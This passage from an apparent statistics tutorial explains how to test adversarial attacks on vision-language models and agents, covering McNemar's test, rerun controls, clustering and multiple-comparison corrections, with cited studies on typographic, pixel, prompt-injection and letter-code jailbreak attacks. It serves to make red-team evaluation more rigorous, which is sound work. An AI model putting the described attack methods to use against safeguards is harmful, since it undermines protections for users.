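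The 16% flip rate in the invented evaluation is therefore far above what a rerun at temperature zero would usually produce, but below what Kübler and colleagues saw at a temperature of 0.3. With only one clean run, an evaluator cannot tell how many of the 32 flips the attack caused.

This lowers the power of McNemar's test but does not invalidate it, because random variation affects both runs alike. Suppose a more erratic model added 10 flips in each direction to the invented evaluation, for a split of 34 against 18. The net change would still be 8 points, but the chi-squared p-value would rise from 0.0047 to about 0.03.

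### Changes that cancel out

McNemar's test can miss a large effect if changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 30 of the 200 images show the target outcome only when attacked and another 30 only when clean. The statistic is zero and the exact p-value is 1, although 30% of the outcomes flipped. The attack did not change how often the target outcome occurs, but if the model is normally stable, the attack made it unreliable on 60 images. Reporting only the test result would hide this.

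The flip rate has the opposite weakness, because it can be high without a loss of accuracy. Kübler and colleagues tested two ways of storing Llama-3.1 8B's numbers in 8 bits. One flipped 8.7% of scores and left accuracy practically unchanged. The other, which caused the 0.79-point drop described earlier, flipped 9.0%. Kübler and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal to treat a flip rate of 5% or more as a sign of damage, and argue that flips have no principled null hypothesis because harmless changes cause them too.

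That is a good objection to a fixed threshold, but an evaluator can still run the clean images a second time and compare the flips under attack with the flips between the two clean runs.

### A second clean run

Each image has three runs, two clean and one attacked. If the attack doesn't affect the model's answers, the attacked run is equivalent to a third clean run, so it should differ from the first clean run about as often as the second does.

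Because every image goes through all three runs, this comparison is itself paired. For each image, the evaluator notes whether the outcome flipped between the first clean run and the attacked run, and whether it flipped between the two clean runs. Suppose the 200 images with balanced changes give these counts:

| | Attacked run: same as first clean run | Attacked run: flipped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
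| **Second clean run: same as first** | 136 | 54 | 190 |
| **Second clean run: flipped** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The attack flipped the outcome on 60 images and the rerun flipped it on 10, with 6 images in both groups. McNemar's test compares the 54 images that flipped only under attack with the 4 that flipped only on the rerun. The statistic is 50²/58 = 43.1, with a p-value below one in a billion. The attack clearly changes the model's answers, although the error rate stays the same.

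An ordinary comparison of the attacked run with the second clean run would have the same 58 images as its discordant pairs. The ordinary test sorts them by direction, which might give 29 on each side, while the flip test sorts them by which of the two runs agrees with the first clean run.

The flip test's null hypothesis is stricter than the ordinary test's because it excludes any effect on the answers, including effects that cancel out. A significant flip test result therefore shows that the attack changes outcomes, but not that the changes favour the attacker. An evaluator interested in both questions should report both tests.

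A robotics study shows how much a rerun can alter the interpretation of flips. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, worked with a model that controls a simulated robot arm from images and instructions. They tested a program that briefly takes over when the arm seems stuck. As a placebo, they also reran each scene without the program. On a task that involves hitting a block with a hammer, the results were:

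| | With the program | Plain rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts that became successes | 63.5% | 43.2% |
| Successful attempts that became failures | 29.1% | 36.8% |

With the program, nearly two-thirds of the failures became successes, but about two-thirds of those would have done so on a plain rerun. Of the successes, 29% became failures, which is fewer than on a plain rerun. Without the rerun for comparison, all these changes would seem to be the program's effect. The net gain is 13.5 percentage points with or without this comparison, because a rerun has no net effect on average. The comparison only changes how much of the gain is attributed to fixing failures and how much to preserving successes.

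The same correction applies to attack success rates that count only images the model first answered correctly. In the invented evaluation, this rate was 13.3%. If rerunning the clean images made 4% of those correct answers wrong, the attack would account for only about 9 of the 13.3 percentage points.

The second clean run should use the same hardware as the attacked run. In Kübler and colleagues' results, an older graphics processor doubled the flip rate of a plain rerun, so an attack tested on a different machine could seem to cause flips that came from the hardware. Results can also change between sessions. Sheng and colleagues launched the same 324 hammer episodes eleven times with identical code, and the success rate without the program varied over a range of 14.5 points. Chance would explain about 9 points if the episodes were independent, and they could not find the cause of the rest.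 With a hosted model, the provider may also replace the model between sessions. Ramachandra and Li called GPT-4o by a general name that does not fix the version, and they note that the same name may later lead to a different model. The safest design sends the clean, repeated clean and attacked images in random order within one session.

Some set-ups have no run-to-run variation. When Sheng and colleagues fixed the random numbers their model used for sampling, three repeats of 100 scenes gave identical outcomes. In such a set-up, a second clean run duplicates the first, and every flip in the attacked run must come from the change to the image. An image with random noise or harmless text is therefore a more useful control than a second clean run.

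### Keeping only the images the model got right

Many attack studies first run the model on clean images and discard those it gets wrong. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, did so with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and kept 30,940 of 50,000 images. They call the practice conventional and say it ensures that the success rate includes only errors caused directly by the attack.

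That reasoning works for OpenCLIP, which scores each label without random sampling and so gives practically the same result every time. It fails for a model whose answers vary between runs, because such a model gets some images right by luck.

Suppose a model always gets 900 of 1,000 images right and gets each of the other 100 right half the time. If the evaluator keeps only the images the model gets right in one clean run, about 950 remain, including about 50 of the unreliable ones. In a second run with no attack, the model gets about 25 of those 50 wrong. If the evaluator mistook this second run for an attacked run, the attack would seem to have succeeded on about 25 of the 950 images, or 2.6%.

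McNemar's test makes the mistake look like strong evidence. The model answered correctly on every selected image in the first run, so *c* must be zero. The split is 25 to 0, and the exact p-value is 2/2²⁵, or 6 × 10⁻⁸. Without the selection, the table would also include the 50 unreliable images that the model got wrong in the first run. It would have got about 25 of them right in the second run, making the split about 25 to 25.

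Stricter selection reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the evaluator keeps only images that the model gets right in three clean runs, about 12 of the 100 unreliable images remain. About 6 of them go wrong on the next run, and a 6-to-0 split has an exact p-value of 0.03.

The remedy is to select images using one clean run and use a fresh clean run as the control. If the attack does nothing, about 25 of the 950 selected images go wrong in the fresh run and about 25 in the attacked run, so luck in the selection run no longer biases the comparison. If a real attack also makes the model fail on 40 of the reliable images, comparing the attacked run with the selection run gives 65 successes, or 6.8% of 950. Comparing it with the fresh run gives a net change of 65 − 25 = 40 images, or 4.2%, which is the correct figure for the selected images.

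An evaluator with only one clean run should keep all the images and use the full paired table. They can still report *b*/(*b* + *d*), the attack's success rate among images the model answered correctly when clean, as long as they test *b* against *c* and do not assume the attack caused every success.

Selection also affects evaluations that start from attacked images. Lee and Choi's test with harmless twins, for example, used only the attacks that each guardrail had flagged. Part of a guardrail's score may reflect chance, since a guardrail that decided by coin flip would clear the twin half the time. Rerunning the flagged attack images would show how many verdicts change when the image stays the same.

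Comparing methods also becomes harder, because each method selects its own images. Lee and Choi tried a second procedure that extracts the command from the page and then compares it with the user's instruction. With Qwen3-VL-32B, this procedure caught 70% of attacks instead of 48%, but the share of harmless twins it cleared fell from 70% to 56%. They attribute part of the drop to the extra attacks the second procedure caught, which the model had found hardest to read. A fairer comparison would use only the attacks that both procedures caught, or report results on all attacks.

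### Several questions about one image

McNemar's test requires independent observations, but evaluators often break this requirement by asking several questions about each image or sampling several answers to each question. If an evaluator asks five questions about an image and the attack hides part of it, the model may get all five wrong. The test counts these errors as five independent pieces of evidence, although they are closer to one.

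The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures the dependence using the scores from the sign-flip test, which are +1 for a pair in *b*, −1 for a pair in *c* and 0 for the rest. It is the correlation between the scores of two questions about the same image. The ICC is 0 if the attack affects the two answers independently and 1 if it always affects them in the same way.

If each score has variance *v* and an image has *m* questions, the sum of its scores has variance *mv* from the questions themselves and *m*(*m* − 1) × ICC × *v* from the correlations between them. Dividing by *mv*, the variance with independent questions, gives the design effect:

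design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Suppose the 200 pairs of the invented evaluation come from 40 images with five questions each, and the ICC is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the true variance is 2.2 times what McNemar's test assumes. Dividing the chi-squared statistic by 2.2 to correct for this lowers it from 8.0 to 3.6 and raises the p-value from 0.0047 to 0.057, so the result is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

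If the evaluator ignores the clustering, the test produces too many false positives. With a design effect of 2.2, a test at the 5% level has an actual false-positive rate of about 19% in large samples. The 200 pairs contain about as much information as 91 independent ones (200/2.2).

Asking more questions about the same images soon adds little information. With an ICC of 0.3, 40 images are equivalent to 40 independent pairs at one question per image, 91 at five and 119 at twenty. The limit is 40/0.3 ≈ 133 pairs, however many questions are asked. New images are therefore usually a better use of the budget than more questions or draws per image.

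The ICC in this formula concerns the change between the two runs, not the answers themselves. If the model gets all five questions about a blurred image wrong in both runs, all five change scores are zero. Shared difficulty alone therefore does not produce a large design effect, which requires the attack to affect questions about the same image in similar ways.

### How much clustering matters in practice

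Kotawala measured the design effect for comparisons between language models on MMLU-Pro, whose 12,032 questions fall into 14 subjects. Each subject was a cluster of about 859 questions, and the paired scores were the differences between two models' scores. For the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models in the top ten, the median ICC was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.9 because the formula multiplies the ICC by the cluster size.

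The largest design effect was 31.5, for the models ranked fourth and fifth. Their overall scores differed by 6.6 points, but the gap varied greatly by subject. If the questions were independent, detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take 432 questions. With subjects treated as clusters, it would take 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. Accounting for clustering raised the number of pairs for which the benchmark was too small from four to six, out of nine.

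This result depends on the choice of clusters. When Kotawala assigned questions to 14 random groups, the count went back to four, as it should. When the groups were four levels of difficulty, the benchmark was too small for all nine pairs. An evaluator should define the clusters based on how the data arose, before seeing the results. The choice also depends on the intended claim, because variation between subjects adds uncertainty to a claim about subjects in general, but not to a claim about a fixed mix of these 14. Evaluators of attacks nearly always want to know about new images, so the image is the natural cluster.

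Adjusting for clustering sometimes makes almost no difference. Lee and Choi's 6,168 pairs come from about 2,054 web pages, with up to five user instructions per page, so they treated each page as a cluster when calculating intervals. For the best guardrail, which cleared 80% of the twins, the interval is 78.5% to 80.9%. Ignoring the pages would give an interval of practically the same width. The adjustment also makes little difference in the robot experiment, which ran each of 324 scenes three times with the program and three times without it. Sheng and colleagues warned that McNemar's test might be anti-conservative and treated scenes as clusters. Their interval for the 13.5-point gain is 9.4 to 17.7 points, and treating all 972 pairs as independent would give about 9.4 to 17.6.

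Clustering can even make an interval narrower. Ramachandra and Li compared a hand-written prompt with an automatically selected one on 40 people, each with three morphs made by different methods. The hand-written prompt missed 70.0% of the morphs and the selected one 19.2%. With people as clusters, the interval for the difference of 50.8 points is 43.3 to 58.3. Treating the 120 morphs as independent would widen it to about 42 to 60. The difference ranged from 27.5 points for one morphing method to 80 for another. Each person contributed one morph per method, so resampling people kept the mix of methods constant, whereas resampling single morphs would have let it vary.

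An evaluator cannot know in advance which of these cases applies. The adjustment has little downside when the dependence is weak, so it is sensible to make it whenever several pairs share an image.

### One number for each image

The simplest remedy is to calculate one difference per image and analyse those. For image *k*, let *n*ₖ be the number of questions, *b*ₖ the number with the target outcome only when attacked, and *c*ₖ the number with it only when clean. The image's difference is

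*d*ₖ = (*b*ₖ − *c*ₖ)/*n*ₖ

Suppose the 32 discordant pairs of the invented evaluation fall on its 40 images like this:

| Number of images | *b*ₖ − *c*ₖ for each | Total change | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3 | +9 | 27 |
| 6 | +2 | +12 | 24 |
| 3 | +1 | +3 | 3 |
| 4 | −2 | −8 | 16 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **40** | | **+16** | **70** |

Dividing each change by five gives the 40 differences. Their average is 0.08, the same net change of 8 points as before. A t-test on the 40 values gives a p-value of about 0.055 and a 95% interval from −0.2 to 16.2 points. The Wald interval that treats all 200 pairs as independent was 2.6 to 13.4 points. The sign-flip test also works here if it flips the sign of each image's difference instead of each question's.

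Averaging also works for repeated draws. If an evaluator draws three clean and three attacked answers per question, as Chen and colleagues did in their main experiment, there is no natural way to pair individual clean and attacked draws. Different pairings give different values of *b* and *c*, although *b* − *c* stays the same. It is better to subtract the average of the clean draws from the average of the attacked draws for each question. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software agents' memory across several sessions, runs each item with several random seeds. Its main analysis uses one difference per item, with a McNemar test that pools all the seeds as a secondary check.

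Counting an image as a success if any draw succeeds measures a different outcome from averaging the draws. Ramachandra and Li treated a morph as detected if at least one of three answers flagged it. The selected prompt then missed 19.2% of morphs, compared with 23.3% for a single answer. That rule suits a system that asks three times, but both sides of the comparison have to use it.

The cluster bootstrap is a paired bootstrap that resamples whole images, each with all its questions, instead of single pairs. It needs no estimate of the ICC. For the table above, the interval is about 0 to 16 points. With few images, bootstrap intervals tend to be slightly too narrow, which matters here because the lower end is so close to zero.

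Statisticians have also adapted McNemar's test to clusters. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which checked whether relatives could answer questions on behalf of patients, uses a version by Durkalski and colleagues because each patient and relative answered several questions. The statistic is

χ² = (sum of all *d*ₖ)² / (sum of all *d*ₖ²)

When every image has the same number of questions, the division by *n*ₖ cancels out, and the table above gives 16²/70 = 3.66 and a p-value of 0.056. With one question per image, every squared change is 1 or 0, and the formula becomes the ordinary (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*).

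The formula gives each image equal weight, so an image with two questions counts as much as one with ten. That is reasonable if the claim is about images. But if the number of questions per image varies greatly, the average of the *d*ₖ may not match the net change across all questions. *Adjustment to the McNemar's Test for the Analysis of Clustered Matched-Pair Data* (McCarthy, 2007) describes an alternative by Obuchowski that does not assume the same correlation within every cluster. The R package *clust.bin.pair* (Gopstein, 2018) provides both tests and two others. Its documentation on CRAN, R's package archive, includes the ordinary McNemar test for comparison but notes that it is unsuitable for clustered data.

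Regression models are more flexible and can also account for the type of question or the position of the attack. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* uses two kinds of regression to analyse five language models' answers to the same 100 questions about orthodontics. Generalised estimating equations estimate average rates and adjust the standard errors for the correlation within each cluster. A logistic mixed model gives each cluster its own baseline, called a random intercept, to allow for some questions being harder than others.

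For attacks, a random intercept for each image is usually not enough. It lets images differ in difficulty but assumes that the attack shifts the log-odds of the target outcome by the same amount on every image. If the attack ruins some images and leaves others untouched, the model also needs a random slope, which lets the attack's effect vary by image. Without one, the model can inflate the false-positive rate as much as the ordinary McNemar test does. The ICC from a random-intercept model should also not go into the design-effect formula, because it measures how similar the answers within an image are, while the formula needs the similarity of the changes caused by the attack.

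None of these methods can make up for a very small number of images. Liu and Lao's 6,615 pairs come from only seven images. With seven images, the smallest p-value a sign-flip test by image can give is 2/2⁷, or about 0.016, and it gives that only if all seven images change in the same direction.

### One attack on every image

Images can also share the same attack. An evaluator might add the word "taxi" to all 200 images, or use one pixel pattern that works on many images. Because the sample then has 200 images but only one attack, the test shows how that word or pattern would do on new images, but not how other words or patterns would do.

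Wang and colleagues show how much the choice of word can matter. They added each of 579 words in turn to all 30,940 images and counted how often OpenCLIP gave the added word as its answer. The attack succeeded on fewer than 5% of the images with some words and on more than 20% with others. An evaluator who picked a weak word could conclude, with a very narrow confidence interval, that the model resists typographic attacks. Testing more images would narrow the interval further but provide no information about the other 578 words.

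Whether this matters depends on the claim. If attackers are already using a particular pattern and the evaluator wants to know about that pattern, using it on every image is the right design. To make a claim about a type of attack, the evaluator has to sample attacks of that type, just as they would sample images to make a claim about images.

A simple way to sample both images and words is to pair each image with a different, randomly chosen word. Each pair then has a new image and a new word, so the ordinary paired test accounts for variation in both. Wang and colleagues used this arrangement as a baseline because a person or program screening the images is more likely to notice a word that recurs.

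If the evaluator has fewer words than images, the images that share a word form a cluster. With ten words on 20 images each, the design effect is 1 + 19 × ICC, where the ICC now measures how similar the outcomes are for images with the same word. Even an ICC of 0.1 gives a design effect of 2.9. If every image also appears with several words, the pairs cluster both by image and by word. The evaluator can then use a mixed model with random effects for images and words, or a bootstrap that resamples both.

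## Many comparisons: Bonferroni and Holm

An evaluator who tries eight attacks on five models has 40 comparisons to test. Suppose that none of the attacks has any effect and that the tests are independent. Each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of producing no false positive, so the chance that all 40 produce none is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. The evaluator therefore has an 87% chance of getting at least one false positive, and will get two on average.

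Conservative tests reduce this risk but do not remove it. With 32 discordant pairs, McNemar's exact test has an actual false-positive rate of 2.0%, and 40 such tests give at least one false positive 55% of the time.

A family is a set of comparisons whose false positives the evaluator wants to control together. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections keep this rate at or below a chosen level α, usually 5%.

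### Bonferroni's correction

For *M* comparisons, Bonferroni's correction lowers the significance threshold from α to α/*M*. With 40 comparisons and α = 0.05, a p-value must be at most 0.05/40 = 0.00125 to be significant. Equivalently, the evaluator can multiply each p-value by *M*, cap the result at 1, and compare this adjusted p-value with α.

The proof uses the union bound. For any two events, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), so the probability that at least one happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The same holds for any number of events. Suppose that *M*₀ of the *M* attacks have no effect. Only these can produce false positives, and each does so with probability at most α/*M*. Therefore

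familywise error rate ≤ *M*₀ × α/*M* ≤ α

This argument doesn't require the tests to be independent, and they often aren't, because the comparisons usually share images and attacks on the same model often share a clean run. Dependence only affects how far the familywise error rate falls below the permitted 5%. For 40 useless attacks, the rate is 4.9% if the tests are independent and 0.125% if they always give identical p-values.

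The argument requires each p-value to be valid on its own. If the p-values are too small, a stricter threshold makes the false positive rate exceed the intended rate by a larger factor. In the earlier example of five questions per image, a test that ignored the clustering gave false positives about 19% of the time at the 5% level, or about four times the intended rate. At the 0.00125 level, the false positive rate is about 3%, or about 24 times the intended rate, and 40 independent tests would give at least one false positive about 70% of the time.

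### Holm's procedure

Bonferroni's threshold is strict enough for a family in which every attack is useless. If some attacks clearly work, fewer comparisons are left that could give a false positive, and the threshold can be more lenient. The statistician Sture Holm published a procedure in 1979 that uses this fact:

1. Sort the *M* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/*M*.
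3. If it is at or below that threshold, call it significant and compare the next with α/(*M* − 1), the one after that with α/(*M* − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. It and all larger p-values are not significant.

The stopping rule applies even if a later p-value is below its own threshold. With p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, the thresholds are 0.025 and 0.05. Because 0.03 is above 0.025, testing stops there and neither result is significant.

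Here are ten p-values from an invented family of ten attacks on one model. The fourth, 0.0070, is the exact McNemar result for the running example, and the other nine belong to other attacks:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Holm-adjusted p-value | Significant under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.001 | both |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.011 | both |
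| 3 | 0.0047 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.038 | both |
| 4 | 0.0070 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.049 | Holm only |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.084 | neither |
| 6 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.105 | neither |
| 7 | 0.032 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.128 | neither |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.27 | neither |
| 9 | 0.31 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.62 | neither |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.74 | neither |

Without correction, seven results would be significant. Bonferroni keeps three and Holm four. To get Holm's adjusted p-values, the evaluator multiplies the smallest p-value by 10, the next by 9 and so on. If a product is smaller than the previous adjusted p-value, the evaluator uses that previous value instead.

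The invented evaluation's p-value of 0.0070 only narrowly passes Holm's threshold, and whether the result passes depends on the test. A test that ignored the pairing would give 0.021, which fails both the Bonferroni and Holm corrections. The mid-p version of the paired test gives 0.0046, which passes both.

Holm's procedure always finds at least as many significant results as Bonferroni's. If a p-value passes Bonferroni, it and all the smaller ones are at or below α/*M*. Holm's thresholds are never below α/*M*, so the procedure cannot stop at any of them.

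Holm's procedure also gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni. Before it reaches the useless attack with the smallest p-value, it can have called at most *M* − *M*₀ effects significant, all of them real. At least *M*₀ comparisons therefore remain, so the threshold for that attack is at most α/*M*₀. A false positive requires at least one of the *M*₀ useless attacks to have a p-value that small. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most *M*₀ × α/*M*₀ = α, again without assuming independence.

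Holm requires nothing more than Bonferroni does, so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni is that it extends easily to confidence intervals. For ten comparisons, the evaluator calculates 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones, and the chance that any of the ten misses its true value is at most 5%. The Wald interval for the invented evaluation widens from 2.6–13.4 points to 0.2–15.8.

### Exact tests and strict thresholds

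With few discordant pairs, even the smallest p-value that an exact test can produce may not survive a correction. For *n* pairs that all favour the same side, it is 2/2ⁿ. This sets a minimum number of discordant pairs for passing Bonferroni:

| Comparisons in the family | Threshold | Fewest discordant pairs, all in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 9 |
| 40 | 0.00125 | 11 |
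| 90 | 0.00056 | 12 |
| 270 | 0.00019 | 14 |

With 40 comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00125, so an attack that changes only ten answers cannot be significant, even if all ten changes are in its favor. If each comparison had 32 discordant pairs, the least lopsided split to pass would be 26 to 6, with a p-value of 0.0005, because 25 to 7 has a p-value of 0.0021. Each test would then have a false-positive rate of 0.05% instead of the permitted 0.125%, and the familywise error rate would be at most 2.1%.

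Approximate tests do not solve this problem, although their p-values can be small enough to pass a correction. A split of 8 to 0 has a chi-squared statistic of 8.0, the same as 24 to 8. The approximate p-value of 0.0047 passes Bonferroni over ten comparisons, but the exact p-value of 0.0078 does not. Random sign-flip tests have a different limit, which depends on the number of random patterns. With 500 patterns, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002, so no result could pass a correction for 40 comparisons, however strong the effect.

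Tarone's modification of Bonferroni recovers some of the lost power. A comparison with too few discordant pairs to pass the threshold cannot give a false positive, so it need not count towards *M*. If 25 of the 40 comparisons have fewer than ten discordant pairs, the evaluator can divide 0.05 by 15 instead of 40, which raises the threshold to 0.0033. The excluded comparisons still cannot pass, but ten discordant pairs in one direction now can, with a p-value of 0.002. The evaluator has to choose the exclusions from the totals *b* + *c*, without looking at which side is ahead.

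### Resampling the largest statistic

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible dependence between tests, so they are stricter than necessary when the tests are strongly related. The maximum-statistic (Westfall–Young) method instead estimates the dependence from the data.

Suppose an evaluator tests one attack on ten models, using the same 200 images. The procedure extends the sign-flip test:

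1. For each image, toss a coin. On tails, swap the clean and attacked outcomes for all ten models at once.
2. Recalculate the ten McNemar *z* values and record the largest, ignoring signs.
3. Repeat this perhaps 10,000 times, and find the value that the recorded maximum exceeds in only 5% of the repetitions.
4. Call a comparison significant if its original *z* value, ignoring its sign, is above that cutoff.

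At least one false positive occurs exactly when the largest statistic among the attacks that have no effect exceeds the cutoff, so limiting how often this happens controls the familywise error rate. Swapping all ten models together preserves the relationship between them, so if the same images tend to flip for every model, they also do so in the resampled data.

The benefit depends on how strongly the tests are correlated. For ten comparisons in a large sample, Bonferroni requires a *z* value of 2.81, or a p-value of 0.005. If every pair of statistics has a correlation of 0.5, the cutoff falls to about 2.72, or a p-value of 0.0065. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls to about 2.52, or a p-value of 0.012, and four of the ten p-values in the example would pass.

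When several weak attacks share a clean run but are otherwise unrelated, their comparisons typically have a correlation of about 0.5, so the method gains little. It is also only approximate in this case, because swapping one clean run with several attacked runs preserves the correlations but not the exact distribution. Holm is simpler and usually good enough, unless the comparisons are nearly identical.

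### What belongs in a family

The size of the family depends on the claim. In the evaluation with eight attacks and five models, the exact p-value of 0.0070 would pass Bonferroni for one claim and fail for others:

| Claim | Comparisons in the family | Threshold | Is 0.0070 significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This attack works on at least one of the five models | 5 | 0.01 | yes |
| This model is vulnerable to at least one of the eight attacks | 8 | 0.00625 | no |
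| At least one of the attacks works on at least one of the models | 40 | 0.00125 | no |

The largest family, containing every test in the table, is appropriate if the evaluator will search the whole table for a headline result. Smaller families are reasonable if each model or attack has its own conclusion, but the guarantee then applies to each family separately. With five families, one per model, each controlled at 5%, the chance of a false positive somewhere in the table can be as high as 25%.

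An evaluator can claim that an attack works on all five models without any correction, provided that every model's test gives p ≤ 0.05. The claim is false if even one model is unaffected, but the evaluator would then make it only if that model's test gave a false positive, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Passing all five tests can take many images, though.

Recent papers differ in which tests they correct together. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar, September 2026) compared five versions of a VLM: the original, one with a safety prompt, and three with the prompt plus extra training on text, images or both. It applied Holm separately to the ten pairwise exact McNemar tests for each benchmark and model size.

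On a benchmark of 500 harmful requests split between image and text, seven of the ten comparisons were significant for the smaller model. Training on images instead of text lowered the attack success rate from 11.2% to 7.4%, but the adjusted p-value was 0.0885. Holm's multiplier for that comparison was 3, so the unadjusted p-value was about 0.03, and the difference would have been significant at the 0.05 level without the correction. Since the team published three such families of comparisons, the chance of a false positive in at least one could be up to 15%.

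*Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares a pixel attack that starts from random noise with a version that starts from a pattern generated by a trained network. It runs both versions on the same 3,000 image pairs and tests 21 combinations of VLM and attack settings. For each combination, it uses an exact McNemar test for the success rate and a paired t-test for a graded score, and it treats the resulting 42 tests as a single family.

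Before correction, 41 of the 42 results were significant. Holm keeps 39 and Bonferroni would keep 37. When most effects are real, Holm depends much less than Bonferroni on the size of the family. For example, GLM-4.6V Flash's success rate rose by 2.6 points in one setting, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.002. With Bonferroni, this increase would be significant in a family of the 21 success-rate tests but not in the full family of 42. The Holm-adjusted p-value is about 0.01 in either family.

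Shahgir and colleagues print the unadjusted p-values beside the adjusted ones, so readers who disagree with their choice of family can apply the correction to a different one. Their 95% confidence intervals, however, are not adjusted. For InternVL3.5 in the same setting, the interval for the gain runs from 0.08 to 3.39 points and excludes zero, while the adjusted p-value is 0.089. A reader who looked only at the interval would think the result was still significant after the correction.

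Even in a single large family of tests, the number of significant results can overstate the number of findings. Chen and colleagues report five results that survived correction, but they do not count one of them as separate evidence. It was a robustness check on images that overlapped with those behind the main result. They also decided to require three draws per request after seeing results from single draws. No correction accounts for such a decision, because it does not add a test to the list.

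### SudoBench's 270 uncorrected tests

Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) chose not to correct for multiple comparisons in *SUDOBENCH*, a benchmark that tests whether text-based AI agents carry out authorised requests and refuse unauthorised ones. For each combination of ten models and three kinds of attack, they compared three ways of telling the model who may do what against a default without this information, making 90 comparisons of overall performance. They also tested authorised and unauthorised requests separately, for a total of 270 McNemar tests.

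Their two reasons are that they treat each test as a separate diagnostic and that their main claims rest on patterns across many tests, which a few false positives would not change. For example, nine of the ten models performed better against one kind of attack when given a list of the user's permissions.

The second reason is sound only if false positives do not tend to occur together. If the ten tests were independent and the list had no effect, the probability of nine or more significant results at the 5% level would be about 2 in 100 billion. But all ten models were tested on the same 45 scenario pairs, so a few unusual scenarios could produce false positives in many tests at once. Under the worst possible dependence, the probability would be 5.6%.

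Siu and colleagues found that 51 of the 63 significant results among the 90 main comparisons would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, including all nine in that pattern. With p-values that small, such a pattern would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time, even under the worst possible dependence between the tests. The main claims therefore do not need the correction, but the 12 results that would lose significance are weak evidence about the individual models they concern. Another 20 of the 90 comparisons had five or fewer discordant pairs, too few for the exact test to find a significant difference even without correction.

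### Whether to correct

The best argument for correcting is that readers remember significant results and forget how many tests produced them. Testing 40 useless attacks produces two false positives on average, and a paper, a news report or a vendor's competitor can cite those two without mentioning the other 38 tests. Correction matters most when the evaluator has no strong prior reason to expect any particular attack to work.

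Bonferroni's main drawback is that it reduces power. If the true rates and correlation matched those in the invented evaluation, the chi-squared version of McNemar's test would detect the effect about 81% of the time without correction. Bonferroni lowers this to 51% with ten comparisons and 34% with 40, unless the evaluator tests more images.

Correcting for a large family of comparisons can leave almost no significant results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, changed the order or appearance of the images that VLMs were judging and found that verdicts both improved and worsened. None of their 180 comparisons was significant after Holm's correction. If the 180 formed a single family, at least one comparison would have needed 13 or more discordant pairs for the exact test to give a significant result after correction. Their main judging task has only 18 successful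 trajectories per image format, so the lack of significant results is poor evidence that presentation doesn't matter.

Critics also object that the correction penalises thoroughness. The evidence for one attack does not change when the evaluator tests 39 others, yet the threshold for that attack becomes 40 times stricter. An evaluator could get a less strict threshold by splitting the results across several papers or leaving out some attacks.

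This objection is persuasive when someone wants to know about one particular attack, such as one that criminals are already using. An evaluator can name that attack as the primary comparison before seeing the data, test it at the 5% level, and correct the rest as a separate family. The objection is much less persuasive when the evaluator chooses which attack to highlight after seeing the results, because the other 39 tests then affected the choice.

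For most attack evaluations, a sensible default is to apply the Holm correction to all the comparisons that could become the main result, and to report the unadjusted p-values and the four counts beside the adjusted results. When the aim is to screen many attacks for follow-up, it is often more suitable to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

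### Reporting only the best variant

Some comparisons never appear in the table. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 versions of a typographic attack, with different fonts, sizes and positions, and reports only the most successful one. The evaluator has made 20 comparisons, even though the paper contains only one test.

If none of the 20 versions has an effect and the comparisons are independent, the best one will show a significant rise at the 5% level about 40% of the time. With 200 images and the flip rate of the invented evaluation, the best version's net change will average about 5 points. Bonferroni over all 20 versions would correct the p-value, but the 5-point estimate would still be too high.

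Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, show how unrepresentative the best version of an attack can be. They tested 36 versions of a text jailbreak that teaches a model a letter code and then sends the request in that code. The best version succeeded on 81 of 100 requests on Mistral-7B, while the average across all versions was 15.9%. Luck cannot explain most of that gap, because a rate of 81% from 100 requests has a standard error of only about 4 points. In the best version, every letter stands for itself, so the request is not encoded. The 81% therefore shows little about whether the code helps the attack. Testing the plain request without the lesson would help to establish that.

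They recommend reporting the success rate of every version, along with "union coverage", the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds. Union coverage was 100% for Mistral-7B. It is relevant to a defender whose attackers can keep trying, but it accumulates errors as a family of tests does. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of failed attempts as successes, and the errors are independent, 36 versions that never work would have a union coverage of 84%. A fair control would give the plain request 36 attempts with the same judge.

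Held-out images remove the bias that choosing the best version adds to its estimated effect. The evaluator divides the images at random into two sets, tries all the versions on the first, picks one, and runs only that version on the second. Luck on the first set does not carry over, so a useless version has an average net change of zero on the second. The evaluator needs only one test at the 5% level on the second set, however many versions they tried on the first.

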